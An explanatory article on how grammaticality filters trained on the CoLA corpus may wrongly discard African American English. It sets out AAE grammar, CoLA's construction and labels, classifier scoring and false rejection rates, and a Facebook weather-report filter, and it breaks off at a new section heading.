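# Grammaticality filters on generated text and their bias against African American English and other dialects

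## Filtering generated text, and the grammar of African American English

"He don't have no camera" is an error in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and that dominates edited text. In African American English (AAE), a group of rule-governed varieties that many African Americans speak, it is grammatical and means that he does not have a camera. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence to illustrate software that rewrites SAE sentences as AAE.

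A grammaticality filter discards sentences that a model judges ungrammatical. Developers add these filters to text-generation systems to keep garbled output away from readers and out of training data. The model is often trained on CoLA, a corpus of example sentences from linguistics publications. A companion check on meaning often uses natural-language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Both kinds of model learned mostly from standard English, and critics charge that they discard good sentences of African American English (AAE) and other dialects along with the garbled ones. Assessing that charge requires some knowledge of AAE grammar, because a rejection is false only if the sentence was well formed.

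### From candidate to filter

A generator is a program that produces text. Today it is usually a language model, which builds a sentence piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution. The same input can therefore lead to many different outputs.

A candidate is one of those outputs before the system has decided whether to keep it. For example, a paraphrasing system may write twenty versions of a sentence and show only one. Candidates can also be existing text. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, studied three systems that suggest replies to messages, two of which picked replies from a list that people had curated in advance.

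A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and a classifier score is the number it assigns to a candidate. An acceptability classifier takes a sentence x and returns a score s(x), between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability that x is acceptable. The classifier learns from labels that people gave its training sentences, so a score of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that those people would have labelled x acceptable.

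The developer sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and the filter rejects any sentence that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes more garbled sentences, and usually more good ones too.

A filter keeps x when its score s(x) is at least the threshold τ, and discards x otherwise. Ziems and colleagues used such a filter to compile a dictionary of SAE words and their AAE counterparts. They scored pairs of words by similarity, set the threshold from a list of pairs already known to be good, and kept 2,460 pairs. They then reviewed these by hand and cut the list to 1,988. Many filters have no such manual review. A block list discards any text containing a listed word, without scoring it.

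The quantity at issue in the charge of bias is the false rejection rate, the share of well-formed sentences that a filter discards, computed separately for each dialect d:

FRR(d) = (well-formed sentences of d with s(x) < τ) ÷ (all well-formed sentences of d)

Suppose a filter applies the same threshold to 1,000 well-formed SAE sentences and 1,000 well-formed AAE sentences, and discards 40 of the SAE sentences (4%) and 300 of the AAE sentences (30%). Readers of the output would have no way to notice the disparity, because they never see the discarded sentences.

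### Acceptable, grammatical, standard

Linguists distinguish between "grammatical" and "acceptable", which developers tend to use interchangeably. A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules of a given grammar, and acceptable if native speakers of the variety judge it to be well formed. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) treat grammaticality as the theoretical competence underlying speakers' acceptability judgments. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that nobody can observe grammaticality directly, but speakers can report how natural a sentence sounds.

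Grammaticality and acceptability can differ. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" follows the rules of English syntax but strikes most people as odd. Paul McCartney's "this ever-changing world in which we live in" has an extra preposition, but listeners accept it. Plausibility, truth and how easily people can imagine the scene also affect their judgments. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) looked for the same mixture of factors in language models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also responded to those other factors, though grammaticality remained the dominant signal. An acceptability classifier may well have the same weakness, in which case a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a syntactic error.

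Conformity to a taught standard is also distinct from grammaticality. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon guide with recorded examples, distinguishes descriptive grammar, which linguists work out from how people speak, from prescriptive grammar, which schools teach and enforce. "He the store go to" breaks the descriptive grammar of mainstream English, whereas "He don't have no camera" breaks only a prescriptive rule, unless one assumes that the relevant grammar is that of SAE.

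Even Standard English is less uniform than schoolbooks suggest. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Pullum gives the example "a man who everyone seems to think will one day be king". Dickens and Fielding wrote "who" in such clauses, while Shakespeare and Darwin wrote "whom". Pullum argues that the two groups follow slightly different rules, since neither writes sentences like "Whom wants to come and play tennis?", which would turn up if writers were merely confused about "whom". Linguists put an asterisk in front of a string that a grammar excludes, and much of the case that AAE has its own grammar rests on the same kind of evidence.

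When Ziems and colleagues asked AAE speakers in Atlanta to check their rewritten sentences, the speakers disagreed mostly about what one could say in a particular social setting, and much less about grammar. The researchers therefore asked about the two separately, using a ten-point scale from "not very cool" to "cool" for the social question. They also dropped the word "acceptability", because it reminded these speakers of a long history of being told that their English was improper, and asked instead whether the words and their order made sense. A classifier gives only one score to a sentence such as "He don't have no camera", which can be grammatical in AAE, acceptable to its speakers among friends, less acceptable in a job interview, and non-standard in every setting.

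### Seven features of AAE

The features below recur in experiments on filters and other language models. The right-hand column gives something that AAE itself does not allow.

| Feature | AAE example | SAE equivalent | What AAE excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | He be singin' | He usually sings | The baptismal pool be behind the choir stands |
| Copula absence | He nice | He is nice | I coming over |
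| Uninflected verb | She study linguistics | She studies linguistics | – |
| Negative concord | He don't have no camera | He doesn't have a camera | Ain't Mary gonna find out (as a statement) |
| Completive "done" | Sue done sung that song | Sue has already sung that song | "done" before habitual "be" |
| Remote "been" | She BIN married | She has been married for a long time | "BIN" at the start of a question |
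| Existential "it" | It's some milk in the fridge | There is some milk in the fridge | – |

Habitual "be" marks a situation that recurs. "He be singin'" means that he sings habitually, and a speaker would need a different form to say that he is singing right now. The excluded string in the table comes from the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical because it describes an arrangement found in many churches. The sentence fails with a single pool, because one pool stays in the same place and its being there doesn't recur. Green, in *-ing as an Agreement Marker in African American English*, notes that AAE, like SAE, rules out "Dee is knowing the answers", with or without the "is". Yet "Sue be knowing the answer" is grammatical in AAE and means that Sue often shows she knows it. Someone who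 treated "be" as a mistake for "is" would misjudge both this sentence and the one about a single pool.

Pullum lists ten conditions under which AAE speakers must keep the copula, the verb "be", contrary to the popular belief that they simply leave it out. For example, they keep it when it is stressed, ends a phrase ("what color he is"), is negative, is in the past tense, or has "I" as its subject. So "I'm your puppet" cannot become "I your puppet", and "What is it?" cannot become "What it?" The forms they can omit are roughly the unstressed, affirmative "is" and "are". SAE reduces the copula to a single consonant in much the same places, as in "he's" or "you're", and Russian, Hungarian and Arabic omit it under their own conditions.

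Where speakers may drop the copula, they do so at regular rates that depend on what comes next. *On the Boundaries of Linguistic Competence* (Bender, 2004) reproduces nine data sets on this pattern from New York, Detroit, Los Angeles, Texas and East Palo Alto. Speakers are least likely to drop the copula before a noun phrase ("She a nurse") and most likely to drop it before "gon" ("John gonna make it"), with expressions of place, adjectives and "-ing" verbs in between. In East Palo Alto, the statistical weights (higher values mean the context favours absence more) rise from 0.29 before noun phrases to 0.77 before "gon"; for one New York group, they rise from 0.2 to 0.88. The order varies somewhat between data sets, particularly for expressions of place and adjectives, but carelessness would be unlikely to produce such similar rankings across communities.

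The rule for uninflected verbs is simpler. *Outline of AAVE grammar* (Sidnell, 2002) contrasts SAE "he walks" with AAE "he walk", and gives the AAE past as either "walk" or "walked". APiCS Online describes the bare form as the general one for every person, singular and plural. Neither description lists strings that the rule excludes, so the evidence of regularity here is the paradigm itself. The same rule explains the "don't" in "He don't have no camera", where "do" is uninflected.

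The "no" in that sentence is negative concord, the use of two or more negative words to express one negation. In negative clauses, AAE uses "no" or "never" where SAE uses "a", "any" or "ever". Critics object that two negatives make a positive. Pullum replies that by that logic they should accept sentences with three negatives, such as "I ain't never seen nothin' like it". Standard Italian, including the Italian written by popes and newspapers, also uses negative concord. For example, "Non ha telefonato nessuno", literally "not has telephoned no one", means that nobody called.

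AAE also allows a negative auxiliary to move to the front of a statement, as in "Ain't nobody gonna find out", but only if the subject is indefinite. With "Mary" or "the teacher" in place of "nobody", the sentence no longer works as a statement. Pullum presents negative concord as obligatory throughout the clause, which may be too strong. APiCS Online cites a sentence from spontaneous speech containing "didn't none of the children see anything", where "anything" would be "nothing" under a strict rule. Either concord is partly optional or the speaker moved towards SAE halfway through, and Pullum describes speakers who switch quickly.

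"Done" and "been" look like malformed SAE perfect tenses. "Done" is unstressed, marks an event as complete, and comes only before a verb. Sidnell notes that linguists do not fully agree on its analysis, since it sometimes matches SAE "have" and sometimes just signals completion. It can follow habitual "be" but not precede it, as in "Sue be done sung", which means that Sue has usually already sung. Stressed "been", which linguists write as "BIN", places something in the distant past. "Sue BIN singing" can mean that Sue started long ago and is still singing, while "Sue BIN sung" means that she sang long ago. Habitual "be", "done" and "BIN" cannot open a question, so speakers ask "Do Sue be singing?" or leave out the "do".

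Outsiders often misread stressed "BIN". *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* (Rickford, 1997) describes asking 25 Black and 25 white Americans whether the woman in "She BIN married" was still married. She is, and 23 of the Black respondents said so, compared with 8 of the white respondents. The sample was small and informal, but the gap is very wide, and it concerns meaning as well as form. The sentence is harder to interpret in ordinary writing, because the capitals are a linguist's device and "She been married" in a text message could carry either the stressed or the unstressed word. A model that checks whether two sentences mean the same thing could make the same mistake as most of the white respondents.

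AAE uses existential "it" where SAE uses "there". It appears with "is", "be", "have" or "got", so "It's a fly on my back" and "It got a fly on my back" both mean "There's a fly on my back". Some speakers use "dey" instead of "it". The Atlanta speakers who worked with Ziems and colleagues disliked that spelling, which illustrates that much of AAE has no settled written form.

In January 1997, the Linguistic Society of America passed a resolution on AAE. The school board of Oakland, California, had just recognised AAE as the home language of many of its Black students, and commentators had responded with ridicule. *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described the variety as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected the labels "ungrammatical" and "broken English". A vote by itself proves nothing about grammar.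 The excluded strings and the copula counts are better evidence, because we would not expect to find them if AAE were SAE with mistakes.

### Who speaks it, and what to call it

People can get AAE wrong, even if they are African American. Pullum's example is a newspaper column that William Raspberry, a Black columnist, wrote to mock the Oakland decision. Raspberry invented a cab driver who says "I be sayin' hello" while greeting someone. The form can only describe a habit, so the line is ungrammatical in AAE. Pullum finds the same mistake in two more of the driver's lines and in one that Raspberry gave to a fictional version of himself.

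Not all African Americans speak AAE, and those who do don't all speak it the same way. Rickford reports that its distinctive features are more common among working-class speakers than middle-class ones, among adolescents than the middle-aged, and in casual talk than in sermons or writing. Bender reproduces figures from Detroit in which working-class speakers left out the copula before "gon" 78.9% of the time and middle-class speakers 33.3%; before an "-ing" verb, the rates were 50.0% and 11.3%. AAE also varies by region. APiCS Online notes that speakers in southwest Louisiana share some patterns with Louisiana Creole, and that AAE in Appalachia has its own local features. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* describes a continuum on which not every speaker uses every feature. Ziems and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly 33 million speakers, about 80% of African Americans, but any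 such total depends on where along the continuum one starts counting people as speakers.

Scholars have used the names Black English, Ebonics, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American English and African American Language (AAL), but these do not all refer to the same speech. When William Labov described "Black English Vernacular" in 1972, he mainly meant the speech of people aged 8 to 19 who took full part in the street culture of the inner cities. Rickford, in a definition that ORAAL quotes, keeps "Vernacular" to separate casual, nonstandard speech from the full range of English that African Americans use, including standard varieties. Others use AAL for that whole range. According to *What's in a name?*, on the linguist's blog Language Jones, many linguists have moved away from AAVE, and some academics hesitate to use "English" because it seems to imply a position on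 where the variety came from. Its origin is still an open question. Rickford sets out three accounts, which trace the distinctive features to West African languages, to the dialects of British and Irish settlers, or to an earlier creole. He leans towards the creole account but doubts that linguists will ever settle the question.

Morgan (1994) sees the argument over names as a reflection of the argument over the place of African Americans in the country's history and culture. The names also matter for interpreting experiments on filters, because a rejection rate for "AAVE" sentences usually describes text with many vernacular features. If the density of those features triggers the rejections, that figure would overstate the rejection rate for most of what African Americans write.

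AAE shares some of these features with other dialects. Negative concord, as in Pink Floyd's "We don't need no education", occurs in Cockney, Appalachian English, and many other working-class dialects on both sides of the Atlantic. Southern white speakers also use completive "done", though they tend to stress it, and they drop "are", but dropping "is" sets AAE apart, according to ORAAL. Habitual "be" occurs in Irish English, but Rickford finds that both it and stressed "BIN" are rare or absent in white American vernaculars. A filter that rejects negative concord would therefore affect speakers of many dialects, while one that rejects "BIN" would affect almost only speakers of AAE. Lucy and colleagues caution that experiments that vary a feature of the language show how a system responds to that feature, which is different from how it treats a group of people.

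## The CoLA corpus and whose judgments it records

A classifier needs examples of unacceptable sentences to learn to recognize them, but ordinary text contains few because native speakers seldom produce any. Linguists make them up for articles on syntax, which usually argue for a rule by setting a sentence that follows it beside one that breaks it. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) gathered 10,657 example sentences of both kinds from 23 linguistics publications and released them as the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). They wanted to measure how much grammar neural networks learn and to provide evidence in an old debate about how much of grammar is innate. They did not list screening generated text as a purpose, but developers have since used the corpus for this.

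### Where the sentences and labels come from

CoLA's sentences come from 23 publications, ranging from John Ross's 1967 dissertation to textbooks from 2013. Three works supply about 42% of the sentences: an undergraduate syntax textbook by Kim and Sells (1,965 sentences), Beth Levin's reference work on English verbs (1,459) and Ross's dissertation (1,029), which deals with the limits on moving words to form questions and similar constructions. Six syntax textbooks, including Kim and Sells's, make up half the corpus. Most of the rest comes from specialist studies of topics such as comparatives, coordination, passives and relative clauses. Warstadt and colleagues aimed for variety in grammatical phenomena, period and intended readership, but they don't list dialect variation as a topic of any of the works.

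Each label is, wherever possible, the judgment that the publication's author printed. Linguists usually rely on their own intuition for these judgments or ask other native speakers. The label is either yes or no. Fewer than 3% of the examples had an intermediate mark, and the compilers left out those marked "?" or "#" and counted "??" and "\*?" as unacceptable. Lau and colleagues had argued that acceptability comes in degrees. Warstadt and colleagues replied that yes-or-no labels were good enough for their purposes, since linguists generally design their examples to be clear-cut. Linguists do work this way, but an example can be clear-cut in one variety of English while the judgment may not hold in another, and an author writing about comparatives has little reason to state which variety they mean.

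Overall, 70.5% of the sentences are labeled "acceptable". The share ranges from 57.1% for an article on relative clauses to 84.5% for one of the textbooks.

The compilers also edited some of the text. Where a linguist had combined two examples in one, as in "Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast", they wrote out both. They completed fragments, so that "\*The Bill's book" became "\*The Bill's book has a red cover". They also limited the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus (BNC), a collection of about 100 million words of British English, because the models they planned to test could not handle rarer ones, so "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily". A limit based on British usage could exclude spellings particular to AAE. It would not exclude most of the grammar, since a sentence like "He don't have no camera" consists entirely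 of common words.

The documentation that accompanies the data, *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), describes four columns: a code for the source, the label, the author's original mark and the sentence. None of them records the variety of English. Many developers never see the source codes, because they get CoLA as part of GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks for testing models. The GLUE copy on Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, has only the sentence, the label and a row number. Most labels record the opinion of one linguist, or of a few co-authors, about a sentence invented to make a point, but another copy on Hugging Face lists the labels under the heading "mean_human", which suggests an average over many people.

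### Taught rules and learned rules

CoLA includes three kinds of unacceptable sentence. Morphological violations use the wrong form of a word, as in "Maryann should leaving". Syntactic violations break a rule of sentence structure, as in "What did Bill buy potatoes and?" Semantic violations use a word whose meaning does not fit, as in "Kim persuaded it to rain".

Warstadt and colleagues removed four other kinds of sentence by hand. They dropped sentences that are odd only because of how the world works ("Bill fell off the ladder in an hour"), sentences that are fine except on one intended reading ("He loves John", where "he" is supposed to be John), and sentences with invented words ("This train is arrivable"). They also dropped violations of prescriptive rules, such as "Prepositions are good to end sentences with", reasoning that speakers generally do not learn such rules naturally. The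 documentation lists the first three exclusions but not the fourth, so a developer who read only that file would not learn of it.

Excluding violations of schoolroom rules does not necessarily stop a classifier trained on CoLA from penalising AAE for being non-standard, because whether a rule is taught or naturally learned depends on the speaker. A child who grows up with SAE acquires the "-s" in "she walks" without instruction. For a child who grows up with AAE, where "she walk" is the regular form, the "-s" may be a rule learned at school. Someone thinking of the first child will classify "she walk" as a morphological violation and keep it in the corpus as an example of bad English, while someone thinking of the second will classify it as a breach of a prescriptive rule and exclude it.

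The exclusion therefore protects what SAE speakers say despite being taught not to, but gives AAE speakers no such protection. It also could not have supplied the AAE sentences labeled "acceptable" that a classifier would need most.

Even within standard English, it is hard to separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The copy of CoLA with the "mean_human" heading labels "Jack is the person with whom Jenny fell in love with" unacceptable, but listeners accept the same doubled preposition in Paul McCartney's "in which we live in". A linguist could call the doubling a true violation, a slip that people overlook, or a matter of style, and the corpus records only one of those opinions.

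### How well native speakers agree with the labels

Linguists disagree about how reliable published judgments are. Warstadt and colleagues took no side, but they checked a sample of CoLA's labels by having five linguistics doctoral students, all native English speakers, judge 200 sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. On average, a student agreed with the corpus label 86.1% of the time. The students' majority vote matched 87% of the labels and contradicted the other 13%.

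Some of the conflict comes from mistakes in converting scanned pages to text, which can garble a sentence or drop its asterisk. Warstadt and colleagues estimated that these mistakes affect 1–2% of the corpus. After allowing two percentage points for them, the researchers attributed the other eleven, or 22 sentences out of 200, to missing context or to real differences between the dialect of the linguist who wrote the example and that of the student who judged it. They did not report how many sentences each of these two causes explained, or which varieties of English the students spoke.

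The students matched their own majority 93% of the time, well above their agreement with the corpus. Part of that gap probably arises because each student's vote counts toward the majority, but it is also consistent with the five sharing habits of judgment that some of the original authors lacked. An earlier study by Sprouse and colleagues found less conflict with published judgments, but it asked people to choose the better of two similar sentences, which is arguably easier than judging one sentence alone.

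The eleven points do not measure bias against AAE. A sample of 200 leaves a margin of nearly five points either way on the 13%, and the dialect differences among linguists and their students may have been slight regional ones. The check does show that CoLA's compilers knew dialect could affect the labels, and that readers with years of training in linguistics disagreed with about one label in eight.

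### "My friend have to go"

Warstadt and colleagues also tested whether their models had learned particular rules, using a separate set of sentences generated from simple templates rather than taken from the 23 publications. One of the five tests covered subject-verb agreement. It combined 13 subjects with 13 verbs, each in singular and plural form, to make 169 groups of four sentences. In one group, "My friend has to go" and "My friends have to go" count as acceptable, while "My friend have to go" and "My friends has to go" count as unacceptable.

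The researchers wrote that none of the judgments in these tests was supposed to be difficult or subtle, and that they expected most people could get every one right. An AAE speaker who judged by the grammar of AAE would not get every one right, because the starred sentence "My friend have to go" has AAE's uninflected verb. With ordinary verbs, then, one sentence in each group of four is marked correctly for SAE but incorrectly for AAE. The AAE pattern does not predict the other starred sentence, "My friends has to go".

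This was an evaluation, and no classifier trained on CoLA learned from it. It is relevant because it makes explicit what CoLA's labels assume, that sentences are judged by the grammar of standard English, in which verbs must agree with their subjects.

The classifiers trained on CoLA did badly on the agreement test, scoring between 0.098 and 0.302 on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A plain language model, scored by a method from Lau and colleagues, reached 0.599. But one CoLA classifier scored 0.988 on a test of basic word order, with sentences such as "Bo the book read". Warstadt and colleagues suspected that CoLA had too few examples of faulty agreement to learn from, since morphological violations of every kind make up only about 6% of it.

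That weakness was an advantage for speakers of AAE, because a classifier that can barely distinguish "My friend have to go" from "My friend has to go" cannot single out the first for rejection. A classifier that did better on this test would score the AAE form lower.

### AAE forms in the released data

CoLA also contains sentences that are grammatical in AAE but labeled unacceptable. The table gives some of them, along with others that fit this pattern less clearly. Developers use the training rows to fit a classifier and the development rows to check it.

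| Sentence | Label | Part of CoLA | Relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| John write books. | Unacceptable | Training | Uninflected verb |
| The defendant deny the allegation. | Unacceptable | Development | Uninflected verb |
| John promise Mary to shave himself. | Acceptable | Development | Uninflected verb |
| The monkeys proud of their leader. | Unacceptable | Development | Copula absence |
| I inquired when could we leave. | Unacceptable | Development | Question word order in an indirect question |
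| She asked was Alison coming to the party. | Acceptable | Development | Question word order in an indirect question |

The clearest case is "John write books.", which is in the training set of the Hugging Face copy, so a classifier trained on CoLA learns from it directly. It has the same construction as "She study linguistics", which is regular AAE. "The monkeys proud of their leader" lacks "are" before an adjective, one of the places where AAE speakers can omit the copula.

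"The defendant deny the allegation" appears in a set of CoLA development rows on Hugging Face. The neighbouring rows suggest that it comes from the 2003 textbook *Syntactic Theory* by Sag, Wasow and Bender, which supplied 460 of CoLA's sentences. Bender also compiled the figures on copula absence from New York to East Palo Alto, so at least one of the linguists behind CoLA's labels knew a good deal about AAE. Readers of a textbook can tell from the surrounding pages which grammar an asterisk refers to, but a data file leaves out those pages, so the asterisk becomes a judgment on English in general.

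The labels are not consistent, however. "John promise Mary to shave himself" lacks the same "-s" but is labeled acceptable, perhaps because of a typing error. The two indirect questions in the table both use the word order of a direct question, as AAE and Irish English allow, but have opposite labels. Some regional forms are labeled acceptable in the training rows on Hugging Face, including "What all did you get for Christmas?" and "I don't remember what I said all?", though the second would puzzle most speakers of SAE. A regional form could thus enter the corpus as acceptable if an author presented it as good, so the method did not rule out acceptable AAE examples. The 23 works would contain such examples only if their authors had reason to include them.

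Other labels are hard to justify in any dialect. "Poseidon appears to own a dragon" is labeled unacceptable. "John wrote books" appears twice, once with each label, as does "Can he not have been working?" "He hit the ball" and "She hit the ball" are labeled unacceptable, while "I hit the ball" and "They hit the ball" are labeled acceptable. The original author was presumably illustrating the present tense, in which SAE requires "he hits". Without that context, the rejected sentences are good past-tense English for everyone, and an AAE speaker could also accept them as present tense. Lost context and dialect both contribute to these bad labels, which may be why Warstadt and colleagues did not try to separate the two causes in their human check.

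Resemblance to AAE is weak evidence that AAE allows a sentence. "Did the child be in the school?" is labeled unacceptable in CoLA's development data, and it looks a little like the AAE question "Do Sue be singing?" But the AAE form describes a habit, and it is much less clear that speakers would accept it with the past-tense "did" and no sign of repetition.

These rows show that CoLA trains models to treat some AAE grammar as error, but not how often it does so. Morphological violations make up an estimated 6% of the corpus, or roughly 640 sentences, which puts a rough ceiling on the number of sentences rejected for an uninflected verb. The true number must be far lower, because the 6% also includes strings such as "Maryann should leaving" that no dialect allows.

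### From a sentence to a probability

A few hundred labels in CoLA can affect a classifier because it starts from a model that has already learned English from a much larger body of text.

In 2018, Warstadt and colleagues trained a network to distinguish real sentences in the British National Corpus from fakes made by scrambling words or sampling from a language model. They then froze that network and trained a small classifier on top of it with CoLA's labels. Developers soon switched to larger pretrained models such as Google's BERT, which had learned to predict missing words in books and encyclopedia articles. They usually fine-tune these models on CoLA, which means adjusting the whole model during training.

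The model converts the sentence x into a list of numbers that represents it. A new final layer turns that list into two scores, z₀ for "unacceptable" and z₁ for "acceptable". A formula called the softmax converts these into a probability:

s(x) = e^z₁ ÷ (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

During training, the program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It then changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. Suppose s(x), the model's probability that a sentence is acceptable, is 0.9 for "John write books." The label is "unacceptable", which had a probability of only 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If s(x) were 0.1, the loss would be about 0.11. Training on this row therefore lowers the score of this sentence and of others that the model represents similarly.

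Hugging Face's *bert-base-uncased-finetuned-glue_cola* is a typical product of this procedure. Its developer trained it with three passes through the 8,551 training sentences in batches of 16, adjusting the model about 1,600 times.

Hugging Face also hosts another BERT model fine-tuned on CoLA, whose scores illustrate the last step. For "Jackie accompanied Rose", z₀ was −2.39 and z₁ was 2.11, which gives a probability of 0.99. The probability for "He washed yourself" is 0.04. For "The defendant deny the allegation", z₀ was −0.48 and z₁ was 0.10, which gives a probability of 0.64. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep this last sentence, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would discard it but still keep "Jackie accompanied Rose". A developer who raises the threshold to get cleaner output could therefore start discarding AAE unintentionally.

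The same model gave "We investigated the area for bombs" a probability of only 0.06, although the sentence is standard English and labeled "acceptable". Because SAE sentences are also falsely rejected, showing bias requires evidence that rejection rates differ between dialects, which single examples can't provide.

Warstadt and colleagues trained classifiers on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 CoLA sentences, and on the full training set. More data helped, but much of the learning came from the first 300 sentences. The researchers concluded that CoLA mainly teaches a model to use grammatical knowledge it already has from earlier training. If that holds for later models, deleting "John write books." and similar rows would probably not make a classifier fair to AAE. A model pretrained mostly on standard English would already treat uninflected verbs as unusual, and the remaining labels would train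 it to classify some kinds of unusual sentence as unacceptable.

Performance also fell when the researchers tested the classifiers on six of the 23 publications that they had held out of the training set. In repeated training runs, the average MCC was 0.348 on new sentences from the publications used in training and 0.223 on sentences from the held-out ones. The gap varied with other choices of held-out publications, and in one of five it slightly reversed. Both sets consist of example sentences by academic linguists, so moving to everyday AAE would be a much bigger change.

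### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of sentences a classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure of performance on CoLA because a program that accepted every sentence would be right about 70% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts: acceptable sentences that the classifier accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and unacceptable sentences that it rejects (TN) or accepts (FP).

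MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

If 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, a classifier that accepts 65 of those 70 and 15 of the 30 unacceptable ones has an accuracy of 80%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (65 × 15 − 15 × 5) ÷ √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20), or 0.49. A classifier that accepted all 100 sentences would still have an accuracy of 70%, but its MCC would be 0 by convention, because the top and bottom of the fraction would both be zero. Hugging Face's *bert_base_train_cola* comes close to this, with an accuracy of 69.4% and an MCC of 0.080.

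The best classifier in the original 2018 experiments had an MCC of 0.341 on the familiar publications and 0.281 on the held-out ones, while the five doctoral students averaged 0.644 and 0.738. Fine-tuned BERT models closed most of that gap. The typical one described above scores 0.581, and Hugging Face's *bert-base-cased-finetuned-cola* scores 0.596. HyperAI's *Linguistic Acceptability On Cola*, a list of published results, includes a later version of BERT with extra features computed from its internal connections, which has an MCC of 0.726 and an accuracy of 88.2%. Another entry of the same type has an accuracy of 88.6%.

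An MCC of 0.726 is slightly higher than the 0.713 that the students' majority vote achieved on their 200 sentences, but the comparison is loose because the test sentences differ. If a model can predict CoLA's labels about as well as five trained native speakers can, some further gains are likely to come from learning how the particular linguists in the corpus judge sentences, including judgments that other English speakers do not share.

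The formula's FN count also gives a false rejection rate, FN ÷ (TP + FN), which is 5 out of 70, or 7%, in the example of 100 sentences. That rate covers only sentences that CoLA labels acceptable. When a classifier rejects "The defendant deny the allegation", which CoLA labels unacceptable, the rejection counts as a true negative (TN) and raises the MCC.

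## How generation systems use acceptability and inference filters

An acceptability score can determine whether a candidate reaches a user, enters another model's training data or receives credit in an evaluation. Between 2019 and 2025, developers of weather assistants, counterspeech generators and rewriting tools published enough figures to calculate how many good sentences some of their filters discard. None of them measured a false rejection rate for AAE, but one team ran a CoLA classifier on real AAE tweets.

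### Weather reports at Facebook

An assistant that answers weather questions has to turn data, such as a place, a date and a temperature, into a sentence. In 2019, neural networks could do this more naturally than fixed templates, but they also produced strings such as "2 degrees fahrenheit with sunny and Light Fog". *Generate, Filter, and Rank* (Challa, Upasani and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook's conversational AI team tried to keep such strings from reaching users.

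Earlier systems generated several candidates and ranked them, often by the probability a language model assigned to each. A ranker can place a good sentence too low because it contains a rare place name. It also always returns a candidate, even if all of them are bad. In Facebook's data, 12% of the weather scenarios had no grammatical candidate. Challa and colleagues therefore put a filter in front of the ranker. When no candidate passes, the assistant gives a stock reply such as "Here's your weather forecast" and displays the details on a card.

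The filter needed examples of ungrammatical sentences to train on. A classifier trained on NUCLE, a corpus of error-annotated essays by English learners, failed on the weather responses because students rarely make errors like "with cloudy skies with snow showers". Its precision, the share of kept responses that were grammatical, never exceeded 56.8%. About 58% of the test responses were grammatical to begin with, so keeping responses at random would have worked as well. CoLA's ungrammatical sentences also come from people, so the same mismatch could affect filters trained on it.

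The team made its own corpus instead. It trained three neural generators on human-written weather reports and added a fourth system that retrieved old reports and filled in new values. Crowdworkers then judged 18,494 responses grammatical and 14,511 ungrammatical. The released data, *Dataset for Generate, Filter, and Rank* (Challa, Upasani and colleagues, 2019), has one yes-or-no label for grammar and another for whether the response states the facts correctly. Like CoLA, it does not record which variety of English the judge had in mind.

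Challa and colleagues' list of typical errors includes a sentence that is grammatical in AAE. They classed "it'll be scattered clouds" as a wrong pronoun and corrected it to "there'll be scattered clouds", but AAE speakers use existential "it" in this position. The network presumably hadn't learned any AAE and produced the sentence by blending "it'll be cloudy" with "there'll be clouds". But a filter receives only the words, so if it learns to reject this sentence from a faulty generator, it will also reject it from one that writes good AAE.

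The best classifier was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words. Before training it, the team replaced place names, dates and numbers with placeholders, since these rarely affect the grammar. The placeholders for numbers recorded whether the number began with a vowel sound, so the classifier could still learn to reject "an 61 percent chance".

The team wanted 98% precision, so that almost every response a user saw would be grammatical. At that setting, the filter kept 72.8% of the 3,829 grammatical responses in the test set and wrongly rejected the other 1,040 or so. It reduced the share of scenarios with an ungrammatical top-ranked response from 29.4% to 2.4%. The share with a factually wrong top-ranked response also fell, from 8.2% to 0.75%, although the filter was trained only to judge grammar.

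Challa and colleagues openly accepted this tradeoff, which is easy to defend for weather reports because if the filter discards one good sentence about rain in London, another will usually do. The tradeoff is worse if the discarded sentences have something in common, as they did here. The team also calculated how many grammatical responses from each generator the filter could keep at 98% precision on that generator's output.

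| Generator | Share of its test responses that were grammatical | Grammatical responses kept at 98% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, some details as placeholders | 69% | 96.8% |
| Basic neural network | 69% | 95.5% |
| Neural network, all details as placeholders | 36% | 25.2% |
| Retrieval of old reports | 37% | 9.8% |

The retrieval system reused sentences by human writers, yet the filter had to discard nine in ten of its good responses. Its mistakes, such as misspellings in the original reports, differed from those of the neural networks, and a larger share of its output was bad. Both differences make good responses harder to separate from bad ones, so the filter needs a very strict threshold to reach the target. These results compare four programs, not dialects, but they show that an overall false rejection rate of 27.2% can include rates of 3.2% for one source of text and 90.2%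 for another.

### When "acceptable" also means accurate

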